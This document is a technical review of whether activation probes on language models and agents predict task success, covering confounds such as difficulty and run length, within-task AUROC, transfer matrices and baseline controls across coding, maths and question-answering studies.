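If the probes aren't following the run, what are they reading? One candidate is length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a baseline for Laguna from the token's position in the text, the logarithm of that position, and the number of turns so far. In pooled AUROC, this baseline beats the best activation probe at every checkpoint:

- by 0.071 after one turn
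- by 0.093 after three turns
- by 0.055 after five turns
- by 0.029 after ten turns

Its within-task AUROC is 0.502 to 0.503. At a fixed turn, length varies with things like the size of the problem description and of the files the agent has opened, which depend heavily on the task. A linear readout of the activations explains up to 98% of the variance in length, so the probe could have used length as well. With 2,048 weights and at most 500 tasks, the probe probably also fitted some noise.

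The activations also reveal which repository the agent is working in, with AUROCs of up to 1.00. Splitting the data by task doesn't prevent a probe from using this information. If a Django task is in the test set, other Django tasks are still in the training set, so the probe can learn that the agent does well on Django in general. Holding out whole repositories would prevent this.

Length causes another problem when researchers cut runs at a fraction of their final length. At the 25% point, the probe reads a 20-turn run after turn 5 and an 80-turn run after turn 20. Multiplying the prefix length by four gives the final length, which a monitor of a live run couldn't know. Final length often predicts failure, for instance because a stuck agent keeps going until its budget runs out.

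Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with their reconstruction of Automata, a published monitor that reduces a run to a path through a small set of states. Its AUROC is 0.630 at the 25% point of a run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar number of turns observed. Final length alone gives 0.614, so most of the apparent advantage at the 25% point probably comes from the leak. A probe on the residual stream would be especially susceptible because the activations encode length so accurately.

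Cutting every run at the same turn removes the leak, but shorter runs still drop out of the later checkpoints, and that alone can raise AUROC. To rule this out on the SWE-agent data, the researchers followed the same 63,657 runs, each at least ten turns long, through every checkpoint. Within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

### The same test in mathematics

Mathematical reasoning allows a cleaner test because sampling hundreds of solutions to one problem takes little compute. Bulut began with 192,315 published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. Most problems (92%) had only one other attempt. This crude measure of difficulty still reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on hidden-state probes had reported.

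Bulut then reconstructed one of those probes. In 2025, Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has written four tokens of reasoning. David's data had one attempt per problem, so they could not show whether the probe was responding to the attempt or to the problem. Bulut used a public set of 128 problems with 256 solutions each, written by the 7-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and ran the text through a compressed copy of that model to recover the activations.

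With eight solutions per problem, the reconstructed probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.849 at the fourth token, close to David's figure. To test the probe within problems, Bulut used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, 5,632 solutions in total. The within-problem AUROC at the fourth token is 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from chance. The same is true at the other nine points Bulut checked, up to token 512.

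The pooled score falls quickly too, from 0.849 at token 4 to 0.586 at token 16 and roughly 0.55 from token 32 onwards. Bulut's explanation is that the early activations still carry some information about the question, which fades as the model writes. Agents may behave differently, because each new observation from the environment can reintroduce information about the task.

A probe trained on all problems together might miss a small signal about the attempt, because difficulty explains much more of the outcome. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation from the activations for that problem and trained another probe on the results. If an activation is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the problem and a part that depends on the attempt, the subtraction leaves mainly the second part. This problem-centred probe is at chance at token 4 (0.490), reaches 0.556 at token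 32, and then stays between 0.52 and 0.54.

The average score of 0.556 is weak evidence of a real signal. Bulut added this check after seeing the main results, and the score is only just above the range of 0.47 to 0.54 that he got by shuffling the labels within problems. At token 4, separate probes for each problem reach AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 on three of the 22 problems and show little on most of the others. These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions are four to six times shorter than the correct ones, apparently because the model sometimes answers without working the problem through. In the third, failed and correct solutions have similar lengths but seem to differ in content from the start.

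Bulut also shows that a researcher with only one attempt per problem can test whether the probe adds anything to a classifier that sees just the question. He planned this test in advance and ran it on two other small models. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including the model's uncertainty and the movement of its hidden state, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test can't exclude a moderately useful signal. Comparing attempts at the same problem gives much tighter limits.

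### Evidence that runs do become predictable

Runs of the same task can still diverge as they proceed. *Divergent Paths* generated 50 runs for each task and model, kept only tasks with both successful and failed runs, and trained a separate classifier for each task on about 33 of its runs. The classifiers read text embeddings (vectors that summarise what a text means) of the agent's actions and the environment's replies. On the remaining runs, the best classifier for each benchmark and model reached a within-task AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

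So the record of a run can contain a lot of information about its outcome. However, these classifiers used complete runs, including any final error or confirmation, and were trained on labelled runs of the same task. The signs of failure might also be specific to each task, such as a particular refund that the agent forgets to issue. A single probe for all tasks might miss signs that a classifier trained on that task would detect.

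Failures also seem harder to predict in stronger agents. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues find that within-task AUROC falls as capability rises (ρ = −0.662). It is 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are rough, because the dataset has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. The Llama-3 models in the SWE-agent data show the same pattern on far more pairs, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the 8B model and 0.569 for the 405B model. A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command or writing one in the wrong format, whereas a stronger agent's failures are more likely to look like competent work until the hidden tests run.

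Evidence from mathematics also suggests that a probe's score near the end of an attempt reflects more than the problem's difficulty. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models. They restarted the model from many points in each solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. This let them separate problems that were beyond the model from the start, solutions that became unrecoverable at some step, and near misses that were recoverable throughout.

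Their probe, a small transformer trained on whether the final answer was correct, has an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text gets 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. A probe that mainly measured difficulty would predict failure most often on problems beyond the model's ability. For the 8B model, however, this probe wrongly predicts success for about 80% of the failed solutions to those problems, compared with 47% of the near misses. A second probe, trained with different labels and a different procedure, used the same hidden states but ranked the near misses and the solutions that became unrecoverable partway in the opposite order. So what a probe measures depends on its training as well as on the activations.

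### Reconciling the strong and weak results

The strong early results of Ruan and colleagues on TextCraft are all pooled scores, so their probes may simply recognise hard recipes. But their agents are small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the trend across models suggests that such agents fail more predictably. Their runs are also short, so the first action can be a large part of the attempt, whereas a coding agent has done very little after one turn.

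Ruan and colleagues could settle much of this without running the agents again, by comparing the scores they already have for runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how much the within-task AUROC would vary by chance if the probe had no run-level signal:

σ = √(Σ S × F × (S + F + 1)/12) / Σ(S × F)

Suppose 40 of the 100 TextCraft tasks had four successes and four failures each. Then σ is √480/640 ≈ 0.034, and the smallest result that could be reliably distinguished from 0.5 would be about 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.034 ≈ 0.60. A result near 0.5 would mean that the early signal almost entirely reflects task difficulty. A result of 0.7 or more would mean that small agents on short tasks do show early signs of failure, and that the weak results for coding agents don't generalise to them.

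The tokens saved by early stopping don't show whether a probe tracks the course of a run, because stopping runs of hard tasks saves tokens even if the probe detects only difficulty. Difficulty can still be very useful for deciding where to spend computation. In a simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues with a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took them in turn. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs brought no further gain. For Laguna, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to help at a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 at 5 million.

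### Difficulty can transfer too

Suppose a researcher applies a probe trained on coding tasks to 200 shopping tasks with four runs each and gets a pooled AUROC of 0.80. This score depends almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks, because w, the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task, is at most 0.005. If the cross-task AUROC is 0.80, a probe with no ability to compare runs of the same task would have a pooled AUROC of 0.7985, and a probe with a within-task AUROC of 0.75 would have 0.7998. Both round to 0.80, so the pooled score can't show whether the model has a signal for "this run is going well" that works in both environments.

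A signal of task difficulty could plausibly transfer from coding to shopping. The model may represent whether a request is within its abilities in much the same way in both environments. Or the probe may respond to something simpler, such as the number of requirements in the instructions, which could make tasks harder in both. In either case, the probe would transfer well without tracking how a run is going. Forecasts made before the agent acts can only transfer in this way, since they give every attempt at a task the same score.

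The other confounds could lower a probe's score in a new environment. A probe that relied on recognising the Django repository would lose that part of its score on shopping tasks. Run length exists in every environment, but its relation to success can change. In coding, long runs may fail because the agent is stuck, while in shopping, short runs may fail because the agent buys the first product it sees. A probe that had learned to predict failure for long runs could then score below 0.5 on shopping, even if the model had a run-level signal common to both environments. A low pooled score would therefore be as hard to interpret as a high one, unless the researcher also compared shopping runs that began from the same request.

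## Setting up a fair transfer test

A fair transfer test changes the environment and keeps as much else as possible the same. Tests on language models often don't do this. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, note that researchers disagree about whether probes for factual correctness generalise. They argue that the disagreement is hard to settle because changing the dataset also changes the writing style, the topics, the way the wrong answers were written and the overall difficulty. Agent environments differ in all of these and in their tools and scoring rules.

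### What to hold fixed

All runs have to come from the same model weights, not from separately fine-tuned copies, and the probe has to make the same kind of prediction in every environment. Predicting success at a fixed turn partway through each run is a good choice because the prediction can reflect how the run is going.

Each environment needs a reasonable number of successes and failures, and several runs per task. The leave-one-out training described below requires at least three environments.

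The prompt format and the token position where the probe reads the hidden state should match across environments where possible. Mishra and colleagues put every medical statement into the same yes/no question and read the hidden state at the question's last token. For agents, this means using the same system prompt and tool-call syntax, and reading the last token of the agent's action at the same turn. The observations can't match, because one environment may return error logs while another returns product pages.

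A researcher can check how much format matters by rewriting some target tasks in the style of the source tasks. Mishra and colleagues trained their probe on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and it did much worse on MedMCQA, another such set. They had 100 MedMCQA questions rewritten in MedQA's style, keeping the answers word for word, and concluded that question format did not explain the drop.

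The layer and the penalty strength should be chosen using only source data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* selects the penalty by cross-validation on the source task, and Mishra and colleagues keep the layer that worked best on MedQA when they test on a new dataset. Choosing the layer that transfers best would require the target's labels, so the test would no longer be zero-shot.

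The simplest rule for standardisation is to reuse the source environment's means and standard deviations. Using the target environment's means would shift every score by the same amount and leave AUROC unchanged, but using its standard deviations would reweight the entries and could change the ranking.

### Four distances

A probe can "generalise" over very different distances. From nearest to furthest, they are:

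- new tasks from the same benchmark
- new types of task, such as bugs in repositories that the training data didn't include
- a new benchmark of the same kind, such as a second set of coding problems
- a new domain, such as shopping after coding

A probe that works on data similar to its training data may not work on data that differs more. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, the probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B have an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from their own task, 0.71 on other tasks that need the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks that need a different type.

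The losses in the medical study are less regular. Averaged over four models, AUROC fell by only about 0.03 on medical specialties left out of the training data. It fell by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. A researcher who had tested only the specialties would have called the probe robust. Testing on a single new benchmark isn't enough either, because the loss on MedMCQA was almost twice the loss on MMLU, even though both are nominally the same distance from the training data.

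*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers the third distance in tool use. It trains probes on the Nemotron dataset and applies them to BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, without retraining them or tuning their thresholds. A good result would support using the probes on other tool-call benchmarks, but not on coding or shopping runs.

### The transfer matrix

The researcher trains one probe per environment and tests each probe in every environment. The results form a transfer matrix, with training environments as rows and test environments as columns. The diagonal holds each probe's score on new tasks from its own environment, and the other cells hold the zero-shot transfer scores.

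*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* reports such a matrix for 25 reasoning tasks. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the diagonal averages 0.836 and the 600 other cells average 0.663, with all but 13 of them above 0.5. Probes trained on arithmetic tasks fall below that average, reaching only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types of reasoning.

A probe trained in one environment may rely on a cue that works only there. Training on several environments makes such cues less useful, so a row for leave-one-environment-out training is worth adding, in which each target gets a probe trained on all the other environments. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, did this with models that answer questions about videos. Their probe predicts whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed for the answer. When trained on all but one family of benchmarks, it still ranked examples from the remaining family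 usefully.

The extra row can't replace the matrix. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), which trains models to predict the next state of a planning problem, reports both for nine domains. Models trained on eight domains scored 9.2% on the ninth, only 5 points above an untrained model's 4.2%. But the matrix shows that a model trained on a ferry domain scored 22.3% on a logistics domain, which the paper attributes to their shared transport vocabulary. For a fair comparison, the leave-one-out probe should also have no more training tasks in total than a single-source probe.

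Each cell needs a confidence interval, which the researcher should compute by resampling tasks. Suppose the target has 100 tasks with eight runs each. The researcher draws 100 tasks with replacement, keeps all eight runs of each, computes AUROC and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling individual runs would treat all 800 as independent. If a task's eight runs always had the same score and outcome, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore resample whole model–task pairs, and Mishra and colleagues keep the correct and incorrect versions of each question together.

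This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of target tasks. Resampling the source tasks as well, and refitting the probe each time, would add the uncertainty from training. Neither method covers the choice of environments, so a good average over four environments is weak evidence about a fifth. Four environments also allow too few arrangements for a permutation test, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* had 25 tasks and could run one. It shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced as large a gap between same-type and different-type transfer as the real assignment did.

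### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

AUROC measures whether a probe's ranking of runs transfers. Even if the ranking transfers, the probe's calibration may not, so the runs it scores at 0.7 may no longer succeed about 70% of the time. A threshold for stopping runs may also fail to transfer.

A change in the success rate is enough to separate them. By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds of success for a run with activation vector h are

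log(p/(1 − p)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(f₁(h)/f₀(h))

Here π is the environment's overall success rate, and f₁ and f₀ describe how likely the vector h is among successful and failed runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of coding runs and 70% of shopping runs, while f₁ and f₀ are the same in both environments. AUROC depends only on f₁ and f₀, so it doesn't change. But the first term on the right rises by about 1.69, from log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 to log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A perfectly calibrated coding probe will therefore be 1.69 too low in log-odds on every shopping run. When it gives 0.50, the right probability is 0.84, and when it gives 0.20, the right probability is 0.58. A monitor that stopped all runs below 0.20 would stop some that were more likely to succeed than fail.

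Adding 1.69 to the probe's bias fully corrects its probabilities in this example, but calculating that shift requires an estimate of the target environment's success rate, so the corrected probabilities are no longer zero-shot. In practice, f₁ and f₀ will also differ between environments, and a single shift will then correct only part of the error.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured all three kinds of transfer for a linear readout that detects compliance, using 20 domains and all 380 ordered pairs of them. Average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, so the ranking transferred with almost no loss. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains. A threshold set to give 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, but at least 26%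 in the worst twentieth of cases.

*Beyond Agreement* (2026) found a similar split in a system that scores candidate biomedical terms. The system improved the ranking on datasets left out of training, but thresholds chosen on the source data missed their precision target on average. According to the paper, a small labelled sample from the target data won't always restore a useful threshold.

Only the probe's ranking of runs matters for testing whether a model represents success in a shared way across environments. Anyone who wants to use the probe to stop real runs also needs a working threshold and should test it separately.

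### The recovered share

A low transfer score can mean that success is hard to predict in the target environment. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model will choose the wrong tool. On a synthetic benchmark, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for two models. On real tasks from BFCL, a probe trained on BFCL reached only 0.736 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If a probe from the synthetic benchmark had scored 0.70 on BFCL, its AUROC would have dropped by more than 0.25, but it would have done nearly as well as the probe trained on BFCL.

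The recovered share allows for this. It divides the transferred probe's advantage over chance by that of a probe trained in the target:

recovered share = (A_source→target − 0.5) / (A_target→target − 0.5)

In the BFCL example, the ratio would be 0.20/0.236, or 85%. For LLaMA 3.1 8B's average scores in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, it is 0.163/0.336, or about 49%.

The ratio also isn't lowered by random errors in the target environment's outcome labels, such as those from a noisy test suite. These errors shrink every probe's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, which cancels when one distance is divided by the other. Systematic errors can still lower the ratio.

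The share becomes meaningless when the probe trained in the target is close to chance. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe trained on Causal Judgement, one of the 25 reasoning tasks, has an AUROC of 0.524 on that task. A probe from another task that scored 0.55 there would appear to recover 208% of the signal, so the AUROCs should always appear beside the shares.

The matrix below is **invented** to show how to read one. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC, with the recovered share in brackets.

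| Source (invented data) | Coding | Web | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.62 (34%) | 0.66 (40%) | 0.71 (75%) |
| Web | 0.59 (30%) | 0.85 | 0.44 (−15%) | 0.71 (75%) |
| Mathematics | 0.66 (53%) | 0.54 (11%) | 0.90 | 0.57 (25%) |
| Tool use | 0.68 (60%) | 0.75 (71%) | 0.58 (20%) | 0.78 |
| The other three together | 0.72 (73%) | 0.76 (74%) | 0.64 (35%) | 0.74 (86%) |

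Transfer between coding and mathematics gives an AUROC of 0.66 in both directions, but the coding probe recovers 40% of what is predictable in mathematics, while the mathematics probe recovers 53% of what is predictable in coding. Tool use shares the most with other environments, perhaps because coding and web agents also call tools. The web probe ranks mathematics runs slightly worse than chance, which could happen if it had learned a rule about run length that reverses in mathematics. Training on three environments helps for every target except mathematics, where the probe trained only on coding does better.

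Pooled scores consist almost entirely of comparisons between runs of different tasks, so within-task scores could change this reading. Here are invented ones for the web column:

| Probe tested on web runs (invented data) | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | 0.75 (71%) | 0.51 (7%) |
| Coding | 0.62 (34%) | 0.60 (71%) |

Nearly all the tool-use probe transfers is an ability to recognise hard tasks, although it looked like the better source. The coding probe is worse at recognising hard tasks but much better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. If the web probe itself had a within-task AUROC near 0.5, there would be no run-level signal to recover and the second column would be useless. The hidden-state probes on early coding turns did have within-task AUROCs near 0.5. So it makes sense to compute each probe's within-task AUROC in its own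 environment first, and to move to a later turn if it is near chance.

### Controls

Even a high transfer score can have an uninteresting cause. Each of these controls rules out a different one.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Leaks between training and test data, or errors in the scoring code |
| Random directions | Many arbitrary directions would separate the target's outcomes equally well |
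| Control task | The probe memorises recurring items, such as particular actions |
| Text-only baseline | The wording of the task or run is enough to predict the outcome |
| Length baseline | The probe counts tokens or turns |
| Environment-identity probe | A probe trained on several environments recognises which ones have high success rates |

Shuffling the labels in *Looking Is Not Picking* lowered the AUROCs from 0.97 and 0.98 to 0.49 and 0.51. One shuffle isn't enough in a transfer test, because activations in the target environment may vary mostly along a few directions. If one of these correlates with success, a probe fitted to shuffled labels can score 0.40 or 0.60 by chance. The researcher should repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, score a few hundred random directions as well, and compare the real score with both sets of results. If one random direction in ten scores above 0.60,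 a transfer score of 0.58 is poor evidence of a shared signal.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

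A success probe that only measures run length would have high selectivity, because length predicts real outcomes but not the random labels of a control task. High selectivity is therefore not enough to show that a representation encodes success, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says it indicates that the representation encodes the probed property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so a control task tests for memorising. Cues such as length need their own baselines.

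The transfer matrix can also include a control task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, the obvious cue is a state's position in the chain of reasoning, since early states have the "recovering" label more often. The paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so a control probe could learn only the success rate at each position. When applied to other tasks, the control probes averaged 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes. Position therefore explains very little of the transfer.

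In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually full set of controls on an agent task. EVOKE is a method for training agents, and part of the study tests whether a model already represents what an action will do. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a goal, a history and a proposed action in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and read the hidden state at the action's last token. From this state, linear probes predicted the action's result, such as whether the agent would be holding the target object afterwards. They trained the probes on 120 games, chose the layer and penalty on 36 others, and tested on 134 new ones. For the control task, they gave every combination of verb, object and receptacle a fixed random label.

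The table shows the "holding" probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases. The right-hand column includes only actions for which exactly the same text led to different results within the same game.

| Input or control | All actions | Same text, different results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B activations | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Control task on the same activations | 60.5% | 56.9% |
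| Same architecture with random weights | 66.1% | 65.0% |
| Text of the action | 68.5% | 52.6% |
| Text of the goal, history and action | 80.9% | 77.1% |

The control task shows that memorising actions can't explain the result, and the random weights show that the model's training matters. The probe beats the strongest baseline, the full text at 80.9%, by a wide margin. The control task alone would have understated how well a simple cue can do. All the test games come from the same simulator, so these results cover only transfer to new tasks, the nearest distance. A success probe would need the same controls in every cell of its matrix.

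A fair test fits text and length baselines in the source environment and applies them unchanged in the target, just as it does with the probe. If a length rule fitted on coding scored 0.70 on shopping and the probe scored 0.71, the activations would have added almost nothing beyond length.

Researchers can also remove a cue when they choose the data. In the video study, Ben-Ami and colleagues first took negative examples only from before the evidence appeared, and elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. When they took negatives from both before and after the evidence, the AUROC for elapsed time fell to 0.527, while their probe still worked in all seven models. For agents, researchers could compare successes and failures at the same turn and with similar token counts.

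A probe can almost always identify the environment a vector comes from with near-perfect accuracy, because code and product pages have little in common. This is harmless with one source environment, which never varies, but with several, a success probe can learn environment identity instead of success. Suppose it gives every coding run the same low score and every shopping run the same high one. With equal numbers of runs and success rates of 30% and 70%, its AUROC is 0.70 over both environments together but 0.5 in each. So AUROC should always be computed separately for each target environment. Subtracting each source environment's average activation before fitting also removes most of the benefit of learning identity. The cosine similarity between the success and identity directions then gives a rough check on whether the probe still uses identity.

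## Transfer of answer-correctness probes across question types

Most of the evidence on whether success probes transfer comes from models answering single questions rather than acting as agents. The model reads a question and writes an answer, and a probe uses the activations during or just after the answer to predict whether it is right. The model has no tools and receives no observations from an environment, so a transfer test changes only the type of question, for instance from trivia to arithmetic. These tests take far fewer resources than agent runs, and researchers have run them on dozens of datasets.

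The studies get their labels in two ways. In some, the model answers each question and the researchers mark the answer. A probe can then do well by recognising hard questions, as probes on agents can by recognising hard tasks. In others, the model reads prepared text, some of it true and some false. If every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. The drawback is that the model is reading an answer it didn't write.

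### Output confidence as a rival explanation

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their ten datasets include trivia, film roles, common-sense puzzles, film reviews and mathematics. The best token to read was the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than the last token of the response. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, reading the answer token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

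They then tested each probe on the other datasets, and most scores were above 0.5. This is very little evidence of transfer, because they scored each probe by the larger of its AUROC and 1 minus its AUROC, which is never below 0.5. They chose this score to catch signals that reverse between datasets. A probe with no relation to the target would nearly always score slightly above 0.5, and a probe that ranked almost every answer backwards would score close to 1.

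Their comparison with the model's output confidence is more informative. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The strongest baseline, Logit-min-exact, takes the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer itself. It needs no training, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct it reaches an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on mathematics. Transferred probes rarely beat it, and when they did, it was mostly between datasets that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense puzzles. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness and no universal one.

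The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Low confidence is a sign of error in many kinds of task, so a transferred probe may be detecting confidence, which is itself a signal the tasks share. The result does suggest that someone who can see the logits would usually gain little from a transferred probe. This isn't certain, because two scores with the same AUROC can be wrong on different questions, and combining them can then predict correctness better than using either alone.

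The transfer tests also use one answer per question, so they can't show whether a probe detects wrong answers or only hard questions. Within a single dataset, the probes can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained on that dataset to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question where the model did not favour the right answer. Running the same test with a probe from another dataset would show whether this ability transfers.

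### Training on many datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more varied training data would help a probe transfer. The researchers assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, trained on 41 and kept eight for testing. The eight cover trivia and science questions, summaries and sentence completion, task types that don't appear in the training data.

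For comparison, they trained other probes on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On new TruthfulQA questions, the logistic regression probe was right 82.3% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat's probes on the eight test datasets, where chance is 50%. The difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one.

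| Method | Training data: TruthfulQA | Training data: 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is right | 63.3% | 64.8% |

The variety of the training data mattered more than its amount. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, and accuracy generally rose as the researchers added types of task. Logistic regression reached 79.1% when the training data also included the test datasets, and the probe trained without them had about two-thirds of that advantage over chance. The difference-of-means probe beat the best of the simpler baseline methods by 12.8 points for Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

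There are two reasons for caution. First, these probes use selected outputs from individual attention heads, and probes on the residual stream were at least 3 points worse. Second, most of the wrong answers were prepared in advance. GPT-4 wrote false answers for several datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the eight test sets, so a probe could have learned how GPT-4 writes a convincing falsehood. This can't explain the results on the multiple-choice sets, where the wrong answers came with the data.

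*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much the same with eight small models. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.61 to 0.96. Training on several datasets improved results on a held-out dataset for all five instruction-tuned models. On two of the held-out datasets, Llama-3B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B gained between 0.23 and 0.42. GPT-2 gained almost nothing.

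The same study found a reversal on HaluEval, a set of invented answers. The TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on it, while a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. Under the scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues, the 0.18 would have counted as 0.82.

### Angles between probe directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the probes' directions as well as their scores. They used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a language model marked each model's own answers. There were seven datasets:

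- Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which mostly test factual recall
- SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage
- BioASQ, on biology
- SVAMP, with simple arithmetic
- GSM8K, with longer arithmetic word problems

The main results are for Qwen's last layer, at the token that ends the answer. Probes transferred among the three factual-recall sets. BioASQ and the two arithmetic sets were isolated, and for most other pairs, the transferred probe had a much lower AUROC than a probe trained on the target set.

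The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and measured how much the probes' nonzero weights overlapped. The penalty did not reduce accuracy.

| Measure | TriviaQA and NQ | Most other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | good | poor |
| Cosine similarity | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
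| Overlap of sparse probes | above 30% | below 15% |

"Orthogonal" overstates some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be low for two copies of one signal but much too high for coincidence. The overlap figures are even weaker evidence, because when several entries carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data determine which one.

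Pairs of probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the geometry of these directions, but a correlation can't establish causation, and similarity accounts for only 35% of the variance in transfer. The reported p-value of 0.00004 is about what one gets by treating all 42 ordered pairs as independent, although they come from only seven probes.

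Cosine similarity also can't explain why transfer often works better one way than the other, because it is the same in both directions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predict whether a model will judge its own answer to be right, which isn't quite the same as whether the answer is right. A probe trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.986 for the probe trained on TriviaQA itself. The TriviaQA probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for the MNLI probe. The cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.132, so a probe can transfer well even when the directions overlap little.

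Azizian and colleagues tried three ways to improve transfer to a target dataset by using the other six together. They trained one probe on all six, looked for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes' directions, and trained a more complex probe that sends each input to some of 16 small networks. None matched a probe trained on the target dataset itself. A single probe trained on all seven datasets came close, but so did adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. With thousands of dimensions, one set of weights can encode several unrelated rules, so a joint probe's success on its own training tasks is no evidence of a shared signal.

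This result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that training on a mixture of datasets did help. But six datasets may be too few, since accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study kept rising as they added tasks. Azizian and colleagues also ask whether a probe trained on a mixture matches one trained on the target dataset, while Liu and colleagues mainly ask whether it beats simple baselines. The labels differ too, because Azizian and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own answer was right, and Liu and colleagues' mostly predict whether a prepared text was true. Training probes on dozens of datasets of the model's own answers would help to separate these explanations.

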